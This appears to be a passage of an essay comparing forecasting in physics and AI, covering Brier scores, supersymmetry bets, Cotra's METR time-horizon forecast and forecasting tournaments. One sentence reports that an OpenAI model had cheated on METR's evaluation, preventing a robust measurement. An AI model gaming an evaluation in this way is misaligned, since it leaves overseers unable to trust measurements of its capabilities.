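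The reply most useful for AI forecasts is to divide a theory into parts and credit only those that produced its success. In the 19th century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel used a theory of waves in the ether to derive equations for how much light a surface reflects. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the equations. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that realists use today's theories to decide both which parts were true and which parts produced the success, so the two judgements are almost bound to agree. The philosopher Stathis Psillos answers that historians can work out which parts produced the predictions without looking at which parts survived.

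Forecasters can meet Stanford's objection more easily than historians can, because they can identify in advance which parts of a forecast produce its successes. When a new model falls on METR's trend line, that supports the measurements and the fitted curve, but not the claim that a ten-year horizon means automated research, because the model would have fallen on the line even if that claim were false.

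## Tests of calibration that apply to both fields

Readers can check a forecast without first settling which past cases it resembles, as long as they know exactly what the forecaster said beforehand. We can put the same five questions to a physicist and an AI forecaster:

- Did the forecaster give a date and a threshold before seeing the data?
- Could the test have shown that the forecast was wrong?
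- Did the forecast beat a naive rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue"?
- Do other models that fit the past equally well predict something different?
- If the forecaster moved the threshold after a miss, did they announce it?

Naturalness does badly on the first question, because physicists never agreed on how much fine-tuning was too much.

### The Brier score

Forecasters use a scoring rule to measure how good a stated probability was, since these questions don't measure that. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

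In *Will superparticles be discovered at the Large Hadron Collider* (2015), 16 members of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined 6% chance of a discovery by 8 July 2016. There was none by then, so their forecast's squared error was 0.06², or 0.0036. A physicist who had said 70% would have had a squared error of 0.49. That comparison would be unfair if the physicist had answered years earlier, because the site's members answered the winter before the deadline.

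A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so any exaggeration makes the expected score worse. Without the square, the rule would reward false certainty. A forecaster who was 70% sure would expect to score 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, and lower scores are better. Nguyen and Fithian used several proper scoring rules to check their estimates of time horizons.

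The score for a single forecast depends heavily on luck. Someone who says 70% when the true chance is 70% will still score 0.49 three times in ten, so we need to average scores over many forecasts to judge a forecaster.

### The Copenhagen wager

In 2000, physicists at a meeting in Copenhagen bet on whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would find a superpartner within ten years. The collider started late and at reduced energy, so in 2011 the winning side offered five more years. Niels Bohr International Academy's *Supersymmetry bet settled at NBIA workshop* (2016) says the winners also let everyone change sides, but few did. New people also joined. By the new deadline of 16 June 2016, nobody had found a superpartner. According to Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016), the 20 physicists who had signed "yes" each owed a bottle of cognac worth at least $100, for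 the 24 who had signed "no" to share.

The wager had a deadline and a clear threshold, and either side could have lost. Extending the deadline made the prediction easier to satisfy, but the eventual winners granted the extension openly, for a reason unrelated to supersymmetry.

The terms also imply a probability. If the same terms applied to both sides, a discovery would have given 24 bottles to 20 winners, or 1.2 bottles each. Risking one bottle to win 1.2 is a good bet for anyone who puts the chance above 1/2.2, or 45%, which is also the share of signers who chose "yes". As a group forecast, 45% scores 0.21, slightly better than a forecast of 50%. The wager is therefore poor evidence that these physicists were overconfident as a group, and it can't show how sure any of them was, since someone 46% sure and someone 99% sure would both have signed "yes". Nima Arkani-Hamed, who lost the bet,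 told Symmetry's *Winners declared in SUSY bet* that he joined because the atmosphere in the restaurant was so jovial.

The winners and losers drew different conclusions. Gerard 't Hooft, who had signed "no", complained in Symmetry's *The supersymmetric bet* that supersymmetry would itself need an explanation. According to the blog post *Not Ever Wrong*, he and Stephen Hawking concluded from the result that something was wrong with the idea, because the LHC should have seen something if the arguments for it were correct. Arkani-Hamed settled his bet but talked about what much more data might still reveal. David Gross, a Nobel laureate who had lost a separate bet on supersymmetry, said he would keep believing in it, though apparently not in its simplest form. He told young physicists to look for something different but said he was too old to do so himself.

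Someone who lost the bet can still believe in supersymmetry without contradiction, because the bet was only about what the LHC would find by 2016. But the loss should make them less confident. Suppose a signer was 80% sure that superpartners exist, and 75% sure that the LHC would find them by the deadline if they do. After losing, the signer should be only 50% sure that they exist.

### Wilczek's bets

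Garrett Lisi, a physicist working on a rival theory, challenged Frank Wilczek to a bet after a conference talk in July 2009. Wilczek proposed $1,000 and a six-year limit, and the physicist Max Tegmark agreed to arbitrate. As Lisi recounts in *Garrett Lisi's Superparticle Bet With Frank Wilczek* (2015), the only written record was his own tweet that superpartners would be "detected" by 8 July 2015. The LHC began its higher-energy run three days before the deadline. Lisi admitted that the collider might already have detected superpartners in some sense, although nobody could announce a discovery for months.

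The three men extended the bet by a year and replaced "detected" with "discovered", which Lisi defined as a signal of five standard deviations. Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016) reports that Wilczek conceded on 17 August 2016. Two years later he still called supersymmetry a live possibility.

In 1981 Wilczek and two colleagues found that superpartners could make the strengths of three forces meet at one energy. One of Lisi's reasons for betting was that eight Higgs fields instead of one would do this without superpartners. For the strengths to meet, the ratio between the gaps in them would have to be 0.74 in this model and 0.71 in the minimal supersymmetric model. The measured ratio is 0.72. The two models fit about equally well but disagree about what the LHC should find, so the fit alone couldn't justify much confidence in superpartners.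 In Lisi's alternative, however, the forces would meet at a lower energy, which would make protons decay too quickly in the simplest unified theories.

Wilczek won his bet on the Higgs boson, which was discovered in 2012. According to Gizmodo's *Nobel-Winning Physicist Worried About 100 Chocolate Coin Wager Over New Particles*, he then bet the physicist Tord Ekelöf that the LHC would find evidence of a superpartner by 2019. It didn't. Wilczek won one of these three bets, and someone who always bet against new particles would have won two, but three bets are too few to mean much.

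The supersymmetry theorist Gordon Kane set more careful terms when he bet the physicist Marcelo Gleiser a bottle of whisky. Gleiser (2014) quotes Kane's condition that the LHC should run near 13 TeV and collect a specified amount of data within two years of restarting in 2015. The LHC collected far less data than that in two years, so by Kane's terms the prediction was still untested. AI forecasters could add a similar condition, such as that a forecast lapses if companies deliberately slow down.

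### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Those three numbers show her uncertainty much better than a signed bet does.

They fit a lognormal curve well, which means that the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. The 20th and 80th percentiles of a bell curve are each 0.84 standard deviations from the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

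σ = ln(40/15) / (2 × 0.84) ≈ 0.58

A horizon of *h* hours is then ln(*h*/24)/0.58 standard deviations above the median.

| Horizon | What it represents | Percentile of Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | No change during 2026 | Below the 1st |
| 16 hours | Limit of reliable measurement on the earlier task suite | 24th |
| 18 hours | METR's trend since 2019 | 31st |
| 35 hours | METR's trend since 2023 | 74th |
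| 40 hours | A working week | 81st |
| 100 hours | Cotra's revised guess in March | 99th |

The latest measurement, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this figure to The Information's report on METR's November update. If a working week means 40 hours, the result is at the upper edge of Cotra's central range. If it means 35 to 45 hours, the result is between the 74th and 86th percentiles.

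Her median was too low by a factor of 1.7, which was closer than naively extending the trend since 2019, which was too low by a factor of 2.2. Extending the trend since 2023 gave 35 hours, closer than both, but METR didn't publish that trend's doubling time until two weeks after her forecast. On the older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which would have given 23 hours, almost exactly her median.

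Nobody could have scored Cotra's forecast properly for much of the year, because she had put about a 76% chance on a figure above the 16-hour limit that METR announced in May. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the measurement for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which spans the 4th to the 92nd percentile of her forecast. In June METR couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated.

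The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November can measure longer horizons, but it isn't quite the test whose results Cotra was predicting. It includes more open-ended tasks, which may give a shorter measured horizon than the old kind of task would have.

If Cotra's range described the true horizon, and the 40-hour figure is as uncertain as the one for Mythos Preview, allowing for random error increases the standard deviation from 0.58 to about 0.75 and moves 40 hours to the 75th percentile. If the human times were systematically off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, or from about the 29th to the 99th percentile. But Cotra was predicting METR's figure, and most of that error would also have affected the five-hour figure she started from. The systematic error therefore casts more doubt on what a 40-hour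 horizon means than on her forecast's score.

In March, long before November, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative", because METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it. Under her January curve, the chance of a figure that high was less than 1%. She announced the change and repeated the original numbers, so readers can score both forecasts.

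The second forecast may be too high. GPT-6 Astra was already out in September, and if horizons double every 3.6 months, a system released at the end of December would reach roughly 80 hours, far above her January range but below her March guess. But METR may not report such a system in time. Its evaluations usually take at least a week or two, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

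Opus 4.6 also led Daniel Kokotajlo to cut the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, a change that AI Futures Project announced in April. An Automated Coder is a system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. With horizons doubling every four months, the lower threshold alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. The announcement lets readers separate this effect from that of new measurements. But being impressed by one model is weak evidence about how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs.

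### Overconfidence and bias

A forecaster whose ranges are too narrow is overconfident, and the outcomes will fall outside them too often on both sides. A forecaster whose estimates are usually too low, or usually too high, is biased. Suppose three people each make 100 forecasts with a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, as Cotra did:

| Forecaster | Outcomes below the range | Inside | Above |
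|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Overconfident, with errors twice as large as stated | about 33 | about 33 | about 33 |
| Biased, with every range too low | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Overconfident forecasters should widen their ranges. Forecasters who consistently expect too little progress are also miscalibrated, but they should shift their ranges up. Telling them to expect even less would make their errors worse.

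One result at the 81st percentile fits all three descriptions. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 don't show a consistent bias either. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

### Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people to forecast various risks and technologies. They were either specialists or "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting mostly political events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

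| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the misses count as fewer than four independent mistakes.

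The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected machines to remove at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Telling them to be bolder, or more cautious, across all their forecasts would have improved some and made others worse.

Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. The institute notes that both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

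Forecasts for a single year did better. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, and the participants in the 2022 tournament had answered before ChatGPT existed.

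A newer panel surveys experts about AI repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If we measure variation by variance, the panel's combined range should be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's, so a reader who consults only one expert will tend to underestimate the uncertainty.

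Most of this panel's early errors on AI were underestimates. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who is on the panel, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September. In a separate survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054, but OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one.

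Todd had publicly argued for fast progress, which may have affected his choice of examples, but forecasts in the 2022 tournament erred in the same direction. He also says that leaders of AI companies erred the other way. They were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months often took six to eighteen months.

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts had outcomes inside his stated ranges, and in the other two progress was much faster than he forecast. If these were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time, so the count is little evidence of overconfidence. In early 2025 Todd didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between it and the older trend. He attributes many of his errors to that decision.

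### Tests that don't carry over

The right naive rule to test forecasters against depends on the subject. "No new particle" is a sensible rule for a collider, although it would have missed the Higgs boson. The equivalent rule for AI time horizons, "no change", would have failed in every recent year, so an AI forecaster who beats it hasn't achieved much. It is better to compare the forecaster with a rule that the existing trend will continue.

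Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, but some milestones happen only once. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. That forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, and neither result can show whether 10% was the right number. Forecasters can collect more evidence by making many predictions about smaller steps, but accuracy on those steps may not carry over to the milestone. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

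The claim that superpartners exist at some mass has no deadline. A discovery could confirm it, but no search could rule out every mass. The claim that scaling today's methods will eventually produce general intelligence also has no deadline and can't be ruled out. To score either claim, someone has to replace it with a narrower one about a particular year, as the physicists in Copenhagen did.

Vague milestones cause a different problem. Whether an AI counts as an Automated Coder depends on a choice that companies are unlikely ever to face, so outsiders would have to guess what the companies would prefer. Time horizons can't be used to tell whether the milestone has been reached either, for the reason Lifland and colleagues gave when they changed their method.

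The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a "rapid" scenario for 2030 that combines prize-worthy novels, years of research completed in days and new cures for cancer. It reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. If AI managed the research but not the novels, forecasters could disagree about whether the scenario had come true. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to presenting the answers as probabilities without considering how the wording may have affected them. It cites an earlier survey by the same institute in which people's estimates changed when the wording did.

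Naming a judge can help, as Lisi and Wilczek found. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and specialists gave 9%. This question will have a clear answer, but a forecaster has to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the progress of AI.
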